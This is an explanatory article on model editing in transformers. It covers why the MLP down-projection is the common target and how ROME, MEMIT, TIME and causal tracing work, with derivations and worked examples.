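# Which linear layer to edit in a transformer, and why the MLP down-projection is a common choice

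## What are the linear layers of a transformer, and what does editing one mean?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost every current language model. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position outputs a score for every token that could come next. Training adjusts numbers called weights, nearly all of which are stored in matrices. A linear layer multiplies a vector by one of these matrices, and even a small model has more than a hundred linear layers.

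Model editing means changing some of those weights after training, to correct a fact or alter a behavior. People do this mostly because retraining a large model is very expensive and ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples) often makes a model forget other things, as *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out. Anyone who edits weights directly has to choose which ones, and the usual choice is a matrix called the down-projection. Knowing what the other matrices do helps explain why.

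### One token through one block

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the example prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of". We will treat "Needle" as a single token.

The model first looks up the token's vector in a table. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that appears repeatedly in recent editing work, this vector has 1,024 entries, according to the model card, Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 0.8B*. The vector then passes through 24 transformer blocks, each made of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block (also called an MLP). Each attention or feed-forward block computes a correction and adds it to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier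 blocks have added.

Attention comes first, and it is the only part of the block that moves information between tokens. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size (normalisation) and multiplies it by three matrices, the query, key and value projections. It takes the dot product of the query vector for "Needle" with the key vectors of "The", "Space" and "Needle" itself, and converts the results into weights that add up to one. It then uses those weights to average the tokens' value vectors. Several attention heads do this in parallel. Qwen3.5-0.8B has eight, each producing 256 numbers, and joins their outputs into one vector of 2,048. A fourth matrix, the attention output projection, turns these 2,048 numbers back into 1,024, which the model adds to the residual stream. The stream at "Needle" can now carry the information that the previous word was "Space".

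(In Qwen3.5-0.8B only every fourth transformer block works this way. The other 18 use Gated DeltaNet, a cheaper mechanism that maintains a running summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing tokens pair by pair. The last block is one of the six with full attention.)

The feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Its formula is

`FFN(x) = W_down( silu(W_gate x) * (W_up x) )`

Here `x` is the residual stream after another normalisation. The gate projection `W_gate` and the up-projection `W_up` each turn the 1,024 entries of `x` into 3,584 numbers, one for each hidden unit, or neuron. The function `silu(z)` is `z` times `1/(1 + e^-z)`, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones to nearly zero. The star multiplies the two lists entry by entry, giving 3,584 activations that measure how strongly each hidden unit fires on this token. The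 down-projection `W_down` maps these activations back to 1,024 numbers, which the model adds to the residual stream.

This gated design goes back to *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020). The original transformer's MLP had two matrices, an up-projection and a down-projection, with a simple nonlinear function between them. Shazeer added a third matrix, cut the number of hidden units by a third to keep the total size equal, and got slightly better predictions, but offered no explanation for the improvement. The version in the formula, SwiGLU, remains the most widely adopted gated variant according to *Prox* (2026), which lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. Much of the early research on editing facts used GPT-2, which has the two-matrix design. Both designs end in a down-projection that does the same job, which makes it easier to compare results between them.

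After the last block, the model normalises the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the readout, a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. The score for "Seattle" is the dot product of the normalised stream with the row for "Seattle".

### Matrices that read and matrices that write

Elhage and colleagues describe every block as reading from the residual stream through one linear map and writing to it through another, which divides the seven matrices into those that read and those that write.

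| Matrix | Reads or writes | Shape in Qwen3.5-0.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query projection | reads | 2048 × 1024, plus a gate of the same size |
| Key projection | reads | 512 × 1024 |
| Value projection | reads | 512 × 1024 |
| Attention output projection | writes | 1024 × 2048 |
| Gate projection | reads | 3584 × 1024 |
| Up-projection | reads | 3584 × 1024 |
| Down-projection | writes | 1024 × 3584 |

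The shapes give the grouping away. A shape lists outputs first and inputs second, so a reading matrix has 1,024 as its second number and a writing matrix has it as its first. (The key and value projections are small because groups of four heads share them.)

Each row of a reading matrix is a direction that the model compares with the residual stream, so changing a row changes what a hidden unit or an attention head responds to. Changing a writing matrix changes what its block adds to the stream, but not what that block responds to. Each transformer layer has only two writing matrices, the attention output projection and the MLP down-projection, and most of the argument about where to edit concerns one or the other.

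The feed-forward matrices also contain most of the weights. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a somewhat older related model, they account for 1.16 billion of the 1.54 billion parameters, according to *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026).

### Each column of the down-projection is a direction

Multiplying a matrix by a vector amounts to adding up the matrix's columns, each scaled by the matching entry of the vector. For the down-projection, with activations `a`, this gives

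`W_down a = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + ... + a_3584 d_3584`

where `d_j` is column `j`. So column `j` is the direction that hidden unit `j` adds to the residual stream, and the activation `a_j` sets how much of it the unit adds. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, use exactly this reading when they edit Qwen3.5-0.8B.

For example, suppose the residual stream has two entries and there are three hidden units, whose columns are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 1). If their activations on some token are 3, 0 and 0.5, the block adds 3 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 2) + 0.5 × (−1, 1) = (2.5, 0.5) to the residual stream. Because the second unit's activation is 0, changing its column would not affect the block's output on this token.

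In a gated block, a hidden unit's activation is the product of two numbers, and the one from the up-projection can be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) stress in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the same unit therefore adds its direction to the residual stream in some contexts and subtracts it in others. Someone who edits the unit's column to push the model away from a word may push it towards that word when the activation is negative.

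The columns of the attention output projection are also directions, but the natural unit to edit there is a whole head. For example, head 6 corresponds to columns 1536 to 1791 (counting from zero), and Hu and colleagues removed it from one block by setting all 256 columns to zero.

### Kinds of edit

Koltcov and colleagues write any edit as `W → W + Δ`, where `Δ` is a matrix of changes with the same shape as `W`. Edits differ in the form `Δ` may take and in the method for finding its entries.

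In a one-column change, `Δ` is zero everywhere except in column `j`. Hu and colleagues report an example from weight-space programming, where a language model rewrites another network's weights without gradient training. An AI agent subtracted a vector `u` from column 507 of a down-projection. This changes the block's output by `−a_507 u`, so the edit has no effect when unit 507's activation `a_507` is zero, and its effect grows with the activation. The edit covers 1,024 of the matrix's roughly 3.67 million weights. One of the 1,024 stayed the same because its new value rounded back to the old one at the precision of the stored weights.

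A rank-one edit adds the product of an output direction `u` and an input direction `v` to the matrix, so `Δ = u v^T` and the output changes by `(v · a) u`. The change is still always in the direction `u`, but its size depends on how well the whole pattern of activations matches `v`, rather than on a single unit. In the toy case, if `u` = (0, 1) and `v` = (1, 0, 2), then `v · a` = 3 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, so the block's output shifts by (0, 4). A one-column change is the special case in which `v` picks out one unit. In general, a rank-one edit changes every entry of the matrix, even though 1,024 + 3,584 = 4,608 numbers are enough to describe it. Most of these changes can be too small to survive rounding. In one of Hu and colleagues' rank-one edits, only 1,037,572 of the stored values differed after rounding. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), Meng and colleagues' method for editing facts,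 also makes a rank-one edit, using a formula to compute `Δ`.

A low-rank adapter is a sum of a few such products, and LoRA is the best-known kind. Gradient training finds the directions while the original matrix stays frozen. With eight products, an adapter on this down-projection would have 36,864 trainable numbers. Liu and colleagues classify adapters as methods that preserve a model's parameters, since the adapter is separate from `W` and a user can remove it. The distinction from methods that change the parameters is slight, because adding the adapter into `W` gives a model that behaves the same, up to rounding.

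Fine-tuning one matrix puts no limit on the form of `Δ`. Gradient training can change all 3.67 million entries to make the desired answer more likely. Meng and colleagues used this as a baseline, training only the down-projection of a single block. The baseline is useful because it separates the question of which matrix to change from the question of how to compute the change.

### Three measures of an edit

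Suppose the edit is supposed to make the model believe that the Space Needle is in Paris. (Researchers like false facts for this purpose, since the model cannot have learned them already.)

- **Edit success** is how often the model gives the new answer on the prompt used for the edit. After "The Space Needle is located in the city of", it should now favour Paris.
- **Generalisation** is how often the edit holds on rewordings, such as "The Space Needle stands in the city of".
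- **Locality** is how far everything else stays the same. Pike Place Market should still be in Seattle, and the model should still be able to write a sentence.

Papers use different names for the criteria an edit should meet. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) uses reliability, generalizability and locality, while Meng and colleagues use efficacy, generalization and specificity. The scoring rules also differ, which matters more. Meng and colleagues used two benchmarks, zsRE and CounterFact. An edit succeeds on zsRE only if the new answer is the model's top prediction, whereas on CounterFact the new answer only has to become more probable than the old one. A 99% success rate on CounterFact is therefore a weaker result than the same rate on zsRE.

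A locality score depends heavily on which other facts the test includes. zsRE uses a fact drawn at random. CounterFact uses neighbours, meaning other subjects for which the old answer is true, because an edit is most likely to affect similar subjects by mistake. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL, accuracy on the random facts fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%, but the score on the neighbours fell from 78.1% to 40.4%.

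The same experiments show why all three measures are needed. On CounterFact, that plain fine-tuning reached 100% edit success and 87.9% generalisation, but at the expense of locality. A second version, which limited how much any single weight could change, kept locality at 70.3% and still had 99.1% edit success, but generalisation dropped to 48.7%, so the model had mostly learned one sentence. Edit success alone hardly distinguishes the two versions, so a high score is weak evidence that someone has picked the right layer.

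### Two meanings of "final MLP projection"

The phrase can refer to the last linear layer in any feed-forward block, and Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 such layers. It can also refer only to the one in the last block.

These meanings are easy to confuse, which could lead to misreading the evidence. Most research on editing facts concerns the first meaning, and the edits are far from the end of the model. Liu and colleagues describe the mainstream practice as editing the second linear layer of early feed-forward blocks, and Meng and colleagues edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The column-507 edit, by contrast, is in layer 23 of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Papers often use "layer" to mean a whole transformer block and count from zero, so layer 23 is the last of the 24.

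Editing an early down-projection has a very different effect from editing the last one. Later blocks receive whatever an early down-projection adds to the residual stream, and they can transform it, cancel it or carry it to other tokens. After the last block, only normalisation and the readout remain, so a change there acts almost directly on the scores for the next token, and no attention block is left to carry it to other tokens. For example, an edit to the last block that fires on "Needle" can change the model's prediction for the word right after "Needle", but it cannot make "Paris" more likely at the end of the prompt.

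From here on, "down-projection" means the last linear layer of any feed-forward block, and "last block's down-projection" means the one just before the readout.

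## What makes the down-projection easy to edit?

A down-projection's output goes straight into the residual stream, so someone who knows the input vector and the desired output vector can calculate the new weights with a formula instead of training them. ROME is the best-known such formula. Its derivation shows how much of the down-projection's appeal is mathematical and how much of that appeal other matrices share.

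### The ROME formula

Let `W` be a down-projection. Its input `k`, the list of hidden-unit activations, is called the memory key, and its output `v = Wk` is called the memory value. These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention. Meng and colleagues treat `W` as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s in which one matrix stores many key-value pairs by making `W k_i` as close as possible to `v_i` across all the pairs.

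Suppose we want a particular key, `k*`, to produce a new value, `v*`. Very many matrices would do this. In Qwen3.5-0.8B each row of the down-projection has 3,584 entries, and the new pair puts only one condition on them. ROME picks the matrix that disturbs the old pairs least. With the old keys as the columns of `K` and the old values as the columns of `V`, the problem is

`minimise ||W'K - V||^2 subject to W'k* = v*`

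where the double bars stand for the total squared error. The solution takes five steps.

1. The original `W` was the best fit without the condition. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives `W K K^T = V K^T`.
2. The condition adds one Lagrange multiplier per output entry. Collecting these in a vector `L`, the new matrix satisfies `W' K K^T = V K^T + L k*^T`.
3. Subtract the first equation from the second and write `C` for `K K^T`. This leaves `(W' - W) C = L k*^T`.
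4. Multiply by the inverse of `C`, which is symmetric, to get `W' = W + L (C^-1 k*)^T`.
5. Insert this into `W'k* = v*` to find `L = (v* - Wk*) / (k*^T C^-1 k*)`.

This is a rank-one edit. Its output direction is the change we want, `v* - Wk*`, and its input direction is `C^-1 k*`. Solving for each row of the matrix is the same problem with a different target number, so we can use the same `C` for every row.

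The first step assumes that training left `W` at the best fit for its stored pairs, which nobody can check. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) derives the same formula without this assumption, requiring only that the new matrix reproduce the old outputs `WK`.

`C` is the (uncentred) covariance of the keys, and an entry is large when two hidden units tend to fire together. Nobody has a list of everything a model has memorised, so Meng and colleagues estimate `C` from 100,000 activation vectors sampled from Wikipedia articles. These vectors can come from any token, not only names. The overall scale of `C` cancels out of the formula, but `C` must be invertible, which requires at least as many samples as there are hidden units.

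### Where the key and the value come from

The key for the Space Needle comes from running the model on text that contains the name and reading off the activations at the name's last token, "Needle". The reason for using this position comes from causal tracing, which the next section covers.

The key at "Needle" cannot depend on the text after it, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. "The Space Needle is located in the city of" and "The Space Needle stands in the city of" therefore produce an identical key, and an edit made on one prompt acts identically at that token in the other. Text before the name alters the key, so Meng and colleagues average it over 20 random openings, half of them five tokens long and half ten. Without the openings, their combined score (the harmonic mean of edit success, generalisation and locality) fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Longer or more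 numerous openings made almost no difference.

The drawback is that an edit to the key for "Space Needle" also applies to "The Space Needle was painted by", which has the same key. The edit does not affect "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which starts from a different subject and needs its own edit.

The method finds the value by gradient descent because there is no formula for it. It freezes all the weights, replaces the block's output at "Needle" with a trial vector, and improves that vector for up to 20 steps. The loss has two terms. One rewards a high probability of "Paris" after the original prompt. The other penalises any change in the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower. This second term guards against essence drift. For example, after a fine-tuning edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL described the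 island as a university campus.

So ROME does involve some training, but of one vector instead of a matrix with millions of entries. An edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one GPU. On CounterFact, ROME reached 100% edit success and 96.4% generalisation, with a locality score of 75.4% against 78.1% for the unedited model. Neither of the fine-tuning baselines described earlier matched these results, although both also changed a down-projection. The formula probably explains much of the difference, but the depth of the edit differed too. The baselines edited block 0 or 1, chosen by a search, while ROME edited block 18.

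### How much of an edit reaches other inputs

Multiply the update by some other key `k`, and the output changes by

`(k*^T C^-1 k) / (k*^T C^-1 k*) × (v* - Wk*)`

The edit adds the same vector for every input, scaled by a factor that depends on the input's key. This factor measures the leakage. It is 1 for `k*` and can be zero, negative or larger than 1 for other keys. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derives the factor from the ROME update and points out that it is zero only when the two keys are perpendicular after whitening, a change of coordinates that makes the activations uncorrelated and equally spread out.

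A small example shows what `C` contributes. Take a matrix with two inputs and two outputs that has stored the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so that `C = [[2,1],[1,2]]`. We want the key `k*` = (1, 0) to produce an output that is higher by (0, 3). The inverse of `C` is one third of `[[2,-1],[-1,2]]`, so

- `C^-1 k*` = (2/3, −1/3)
- `k*^T C^-1 k*` = 2/3
- `L` = (0, 3) / (2/3) = (0, 4.5)

and the update is `[[0,0],[3,-1.5]]`. The key (1, 0) gets the full change. The key (1, 1) gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 in the second output, half the change, and the key (1, 2) gets 3 − 3 = 0.

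If we had ignored the covariance and set `C` to the identity matrix, the update would have been `[[0,0],[3,0]]`, and both of those keys would have received all of the change. But using the covariance makes the result worse for the stored key (0, 1), which the simpler edit would have left untouched and which now gets minus half the change. ROME minimises the total squared leakage, which for the two other stored keys is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, in units of the wanted change, compared with 0 + 1 = 1 for the simpler edit.

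In real models, the leakage between most pairs of facts is small but rarely zero. Hu, Cao and colleagues calculated the leakage fractions for models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. In every layer, the fractions peaked sharply near zero, but more of them were large than in a normal distribution. Keys were closer to perpendicular in larger models. One edit therefore barely changes most other facts but changes a few substantially, and these effects add up over repeated edits.

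The plain cosine similarity of two keys is a reliable substitute for the fraction only if `C` is close to a multiple of the identity. In the example, (1, 2) has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with `k*` but receives none of the change, while (0, 1) has a similarity of zero and receives minus half of it. Still, cosine similarity seems to work as a rule of thumb. Tian, He and colleagues (2026) use it in *AnyEdit++*, where they edit long passages piece by piece. They bound the interference between two pieces by a term of the form `k_t^T A k_j`, where `A` plays the role of `C^-1`, and describe this term as proportional to cosine similarity. They cut the text at its most surprising tokens, which gives less similar keys than pieces of fixed length, and their edits improve.

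### MEMIT: many edits, several blocks

ROME inserts one fact. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed from it, inserts thousands at once. It drops the requirement that the new pairs hold exactly, and minimises the errors on old and new pairs together. With the new keys as the columns of `K1` and the wanted changes as the columns of `R`, the solution is

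`Δ = R K1^T (C0 + K1 K1^T)^-1`

Here `C0` is the average of `k k^T` over sampled text, multiplied by a number λ that sets how much the old pairs count. A typical λ is 15,000.

For a single new pair, this simplifies to the ROME update multiplied by `s / (1 + s)`, where `s = k*^T C0^-1 k*`. MEMIT therefore always makes a smaller change than requested. In the example above, `s` is 2/3, so MEMIT would add 40% of the requested change, or (0, 1.2) instead of (0, 3). A larger λ makes `s` smaller and the edit weaker. Consistent with this, the MEMIT paper reports that as λ rose, locality improved while edit success and generalisation fell, with the best overall balance at around 10,000.

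The shrinkage need not matter much in practice. When Gupta and colleagues made one edit at a time in one block, ROME and MEMIT performed almost identically on GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. On Llama-2-7B, MEMIT's generalisation was lower, at 91.7% against ROME's 96.7%. They also derived EMMET, a batch method that keeps ROME's exact condition. EMMET matched MEMIT's performance only up to batches of 256 facts, and they suspect that the exact condition is the cause. If two facts have nearly the same key but need different values, satisfying both exactly requires very large weight changes.

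MEMIT also spreads each edit over several blocks. In GPT-J these are blocks 3 to 8, and the procedure is as follows.

1. By gradient search, find the change to the residual stream at the last subject token, after block 8, that makes the model give the new answer.
2. Edit block 3 so that it contributes one sixth of that change.
3. Run the model again, since the edit has altered the inputs to the later blocks. Measure how much of the change is still missing, and have block 4 contribute one fifth of it.
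4. Continue with a quarter, a third and a half. Block 8 has to supply everything that remains.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on edit success and 88.6% on generalisation, while locality fell from 83.5% before editing to 73.7%. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three, roughly the same as guessing between the old and the new answer.

When Gupta and colleagues ran MEMIT on a single block, most edits still succeeded in batches of up to 1,024 facts for GPT-2 XL, 4,096 for GPT-J and 256 for Llama-2-7B. Spreading the edits across several blocks helped the two GPT models with larger batches, but it made results worse on Llama-2-7B.

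*DOW-KE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why spreading an edit over several blocks can work poorly. In tests of AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT, on Llama-3-8B, about a third of the wanted change was still missing at the last edited block. Each block writes less than its share because the solution also has to protect old pairs. Later blocks then dilute what it wrote and change its direction. Scaling up all the updates improves edit success but worsens locality. The paper's own method still uses the keys and the covariance to determine which inputs an edit responds to, but finds what to write by gradient descent through the whole model. It had the best overall score in five of six tests. This suggests that the input half of the formula is more dependable than the output half, at least when an edit spans several blocks.

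### The same problem on the other matrices

The formula works for any linear layer, not just those in feed-forward blocks, provided we know what the layer's output should be. But we usually want a particular change in the residual stream, and the outputs of most matrices other than the down-projection go through further operations before they reach it.

| Matrix | What happens to its output before the residual stream |
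|---|---|
| Down-projection | nothing |
| Attention output projection | nothing |
| Up-projection | multiplied by the gate, then by the down-projection |
| Gate projection | passed through `silu`, multiplied by the up-projection's output, then by the down-projection |
| Value projection | averaged over tokens, then multiplied by the attention output projection |
| Query and key projections | turned into scores, passed through a softmax, used to average value vectors |

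For the gate projection, the leakage formula gives the change before the nonlinearity, which can differ greatly from the change after it. Suppose an edit raises one hidden unit's gate input from −4 to 2 on the target prompt. After `silu`, this is an increase of 1.83. Suppose two other tokens each receive half the edit, so their gate inputs rise by 3. If one starts at −4, its output falls by 0.20. If the other starts at 1, its output rises by 3.20, more than on the target prompt. The same input change can therefore produce output changes of different sizes and signs, depending on where the input starts. Some target outputs are also impossible, since `silu` never goes below about −0.28.

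In GPT-2 the up-projection has the same difficulty, because its output passes through the nonlinear function. In a gated block its output doesn't pass through that function, and for one fixed token the block's output is linear in `W_up`, so an exact edit usually exists. The editor finds a change in the hidden activations that the down-projection turns into the wanted vector, divides it by the gate values, and writes the result with the ROME formula. But other tokens have different gate values, so the edit changes their outputs in a different direction as well as by a different amount. Protecting the block's outputs on old text also can't be split into a separate small problem for each row. All 3.67 million weights of `W_up` become unknowns in one system of equations, whose coefficient matrix would have about 13 trillion entries.

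Query and key edits are more limited. They change the attention scores, which the softmax converts into weights for averaging the head's existing value vectors. Such an edit can make the head attend to a different token, but it cannot add information about Paris if no token's value vector carries any. To get an attention edit to compare with ROME, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the query, key and value projections with gradients instead of using a formula.

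As long as the attention weights stay the same, a head's output is linear in the value projection, with the weighted average of the tokens' vectors as the input. But each head in Qwen3.5-0.8B outputs only 256 numbers, so an edit that acts through one head can move the residual stream in at most 256 independent directions out of 1,024.

The same derivation applies unchanged to the attention output projection. Its memory key is the joined output of the heads, 2,048 numbers, and its memory value is added directly to the residual stream. It is unclear how stable this key is. The heads gather all of it from the context, so the same name in another sentence may produce a rather different vector. The input to a down-projection also depends on context, but it depends on the token's own vector too, which the residual stream has kept since the start. The difference in stability is therefore a matter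 of degree and has to be measured.

### Which advantages are exact?

Both writing matrices have these properties exactly:

- The wanted change in the residual stream equals the wanted change in the matrix's output.
- For any other input, the edit adds the same vector times a fraction that we can calculate in advance.

Editing any one of the seven matrices in a block doesn't change that matrix's inputs on a given text, because the model computes them before applying the matrix. When an edit spans several blocks, changes to earlier blocks alter the inputs to later ones, so MEMIT re-runs the model after editing each block.

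So the algebra rules out the query and key projections, makes the gate and up-projections awkward to edit, and shows that the down-projection and the attention output projection are equally suitable. The remaining arguments for the down-projection are about convenience.

One reason the down-projection is easy to edit is its wide input, which leaves more room to keep keys apart. Two random directions typically overlap by about one over the square root of the width, which is 1.7% for 3,584 inputs, 2.2% for 2,048 and 3.1% for 1,024. This gain is fairly modest, and real keys are not random. If many hidden units tend to fire together, the useful width is smaller than the nominal width.

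A down-projection can write any vector into the residual stream, but so can the attention output projection. Neither guarantees that the vector will lead later blocks to produce "Paris", so a gradient search is needed to find one that does. The formula also doesn't account for how later blocks use the output. It gives an error in a direction that they ignore the same weight as an error in one that they amplify. "Least disturbance" therefore refers only to the outputs of one matrix on sampled text, and a small disturbance there could still considerably harm the model's answers.

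### The same formula in image models

Text-to-image models are a good test of whether any of this depends on the feed-forward block. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. A separate text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token. These vectors enter the image model through cross-attention layers, where the queries come from the picture and the keys and values come from the text.

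Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, edit the key and value projections of these layers. To make roses blue by default, their method, TIME, takes the prompts "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses". The input is the text vector for "roses" in the first prompt. The wanted output is whatever the original projection gives for "roses" in the second, where the text encoder has already mixed in the blue. Each new matrix `W'` minimises

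`sum of ||W'c_i - v_i*||^2 + λ ||W' - W||^2`

over the tokens of the prompt, where `c_i` are the text vectors and `v_i*` the wanted outputs. The solution is the MEMIT formula with λ times the identity in place of `C0`.

The edit is easier than in a language model for two reasons. The text vectors do not depend on the picture or the denoising step, so the inputs are known exactly. The second prompt supplies the desired outputs, so no gradient search is needed to find them. Although a softmax comes right after the key projection, the method never has to work backwards through it, because it copies complete key vectors that are known to produce blue roses. This suggests that key projections are usually hard to edit because the desired output is unknown.

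TIME changes 32 matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4, or 2.2% of the weights, in about 0.4 seconds. Over 104 edits, the new attribute appeared in 88% of pictures for the edited prompt and 69% for related prompts. Unrelated prompts kept their old appearance in 68% of cases, down from 90%. In a test with eight edits, changing only the value projections gave weaker generalisation than changing both the key and value projections (60% against 68%), but slightly better locality (69% against 65%).

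These scores are probably too high. They come from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, which can rate a picture as closer to "green cat" even when the cat has disappeared. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated 24 of the edits in *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?*, using a judge that also required the subject to be present. Under that judge, TIME succeeded on 71% of pictures for the edited prompt but only 38% for related prompts.

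The identity matrix in TIME ignores which inputs tend to occur, which is the problem the worked example warned about. When Orgad and colleagues edited "software developer" to produce more women, the edit leaked to the similar prompt "CEO", which shifted in the same direction. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) extends TIME with a list of concepts to preserve, whose text vectors serve as the old keys in `C`. When Gao and colleagues added an extra set of protected prompts to this method, locality rose from 73% to 87%, while success on the edited prompt hardly changed (40.6% and 39.6%). The method also includes a penalty like TIME's λ term. *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes that this penalty guarantees that the matrix has an inverse even when the list of concepts is short.

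Some researchers do edit a feed-forward layer in text-to-image systems. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) lists ReFACT, which changes a single MLP layer in the text encoder. Others make their edits where the text enters the image model. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) replace the narrow layer that connects the text encoder to the image generator in newer systems such as Flux. They use a wider layer whose units they can switch off individually, because repeated closed-form edits to cross-attention tend to degrade the pictures.

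## Are facts stored in the feed-forward blocks?

The down-projection and the attention output projection both write directly to the residual stream, so the algebra gives no reason to prefer the down-projection. People usually prefer it because empirical evidence suggests that language models store facts in their feed-forward blocks. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), which studies how many facts an MLP can hold, calls this evidence strong.

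This view runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- Recall depends on the outputs of feed-forward blocks.
- The weights of these blocks contain the facts. (A block could matter for recall just by passing on what other weights supplied.)
- The facts are in the down-projection, rather than in the gate and up-projections.

Most of the experiments test only the claim about outputs.

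### Hidden units as pattern detectors

The idea goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They treat each hidden unit as a small memory. Its row in the up-projection is a key, which determines what text makes the unit fire, and its column in the down-projection is the value that the unit then adds. (ROME's memory keys and memory values are different. They are the whole list of activations and the block's whole output.)

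"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tested the keys of 160 random hidden units from a 16-block model trained on Wikipedia text. For each unit, graduate students looked at the 25 text fragments that activated it most and searched for patterns that at least three of the fragments shared. They found at least one pattern for every unit, and 3.6 on average. In the first block, for example, one unit fired on fragments ending in "substitutes". Units in later blocks responded more to topics, such as TV shows.

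To test the values, they multiplied each column by the readout and noted the highest-scoring token. If a unit stores a pattern together with its continuation, this token should match the word that followed the unit's most strongly activating fragment. In blocks 1 to 10 it almost never did. In the later blocks the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above chance (0.0004%) but still a small minority of units. One of the clearest cases was a unit in block 15 whose column favoured "part", which was the next word after 92% of the 50 fragments that activated the unit most.

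Columns in early blocks may still store information despite the low rate there, because later blocks can transform what those columns write. Even in later blocks, a single column rarely determines the block's output. A typical token activated between 10% and 50% of the hidden units, and in at least 68% of cases the block's top token differed from the top token of every one of its hidden units.

The key-value reading has held up fairly well as a description of hidden units. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these units with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into interpretable parts, and reports only a small gap in interpretability. However, finding a unit that responds to TV shows is not the same as finding a stored fact.

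*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) tried to locate individual facts in hidden units. It scored each unit by how much the probability of the right answer changes as the unit's activation goes from zero to its normal value, and kept the units that scored highly across many phrasings of the same fact, usually two to five. Suppressing these "knowledge neurons" weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it.

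### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues corrupted the model's input and looked for internal states that restore the answer. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. **Clean run.** The model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record every internal state.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the token vectors of "The Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token vectors. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
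3. **Restored run.** They add the same noise again, but put back one recorded state, at one token and one depth, and let the model continue from there.

The indirect effect of a state is the increase in the probability of "Seattle" between the corrupted and the restored run.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of these points. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had strong effects, as expected, because the model is about to make its prediction there.

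Restoring only the feed-forward outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points at the last subject token, compared with 1.6 points for restoring only the attention outputs. At the last token of the prompt, restoring the attention outputs had the larger effect.

These numbers are ambiguous because the noise destroys the name itself. A restored state might help just by identifying the Space Needle, while some later component supplies "Seattle". To help settle this, the researchers again restored one state at the last subject token, but held the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values, so the restored state could not change them.

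When the feed-forward outputs were held fixed, restoring states in the lowest layers no longer helped. An early state therefore helps only if later feed-forward blocks can process it. For states in higher layers, holding these outputs fixed made little difference, so the feed-forward blocks had already made their contribution by that point. Severing attention instead did not produce this difference between low and high layers. The most natural interpretation is that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers add information about the subject to a vector that identifies it.

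From this, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that each middle feed-forward block recalls some properties of the subject and adds them to the residual stream, and that attention in the higher layers then copies the sum to the last token. They also conjectured that any middle block could store any given fact equally well. The next section covers whether tracing results predict where an edit will succeed.

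### Three steps of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) described more of this process in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model already answered correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple".

In the first step, enrichment, the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name gradually fills with related information. Multiplying the stream by the readout at each depth gives every token a score, and enrichment is measured as the share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens that appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". On average the share approached 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% for the averaged token vectors of the name in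 GPT-2 XL. Cancelling ten consecutive feed-forward blocks early in the model lowered the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention blocks lowered it by less than 30%.

Next, the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token. Preventing the last token from attending to the words outside the subject's name, over a window of several blocks, reduced the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. The critical window came before the one for the subject.

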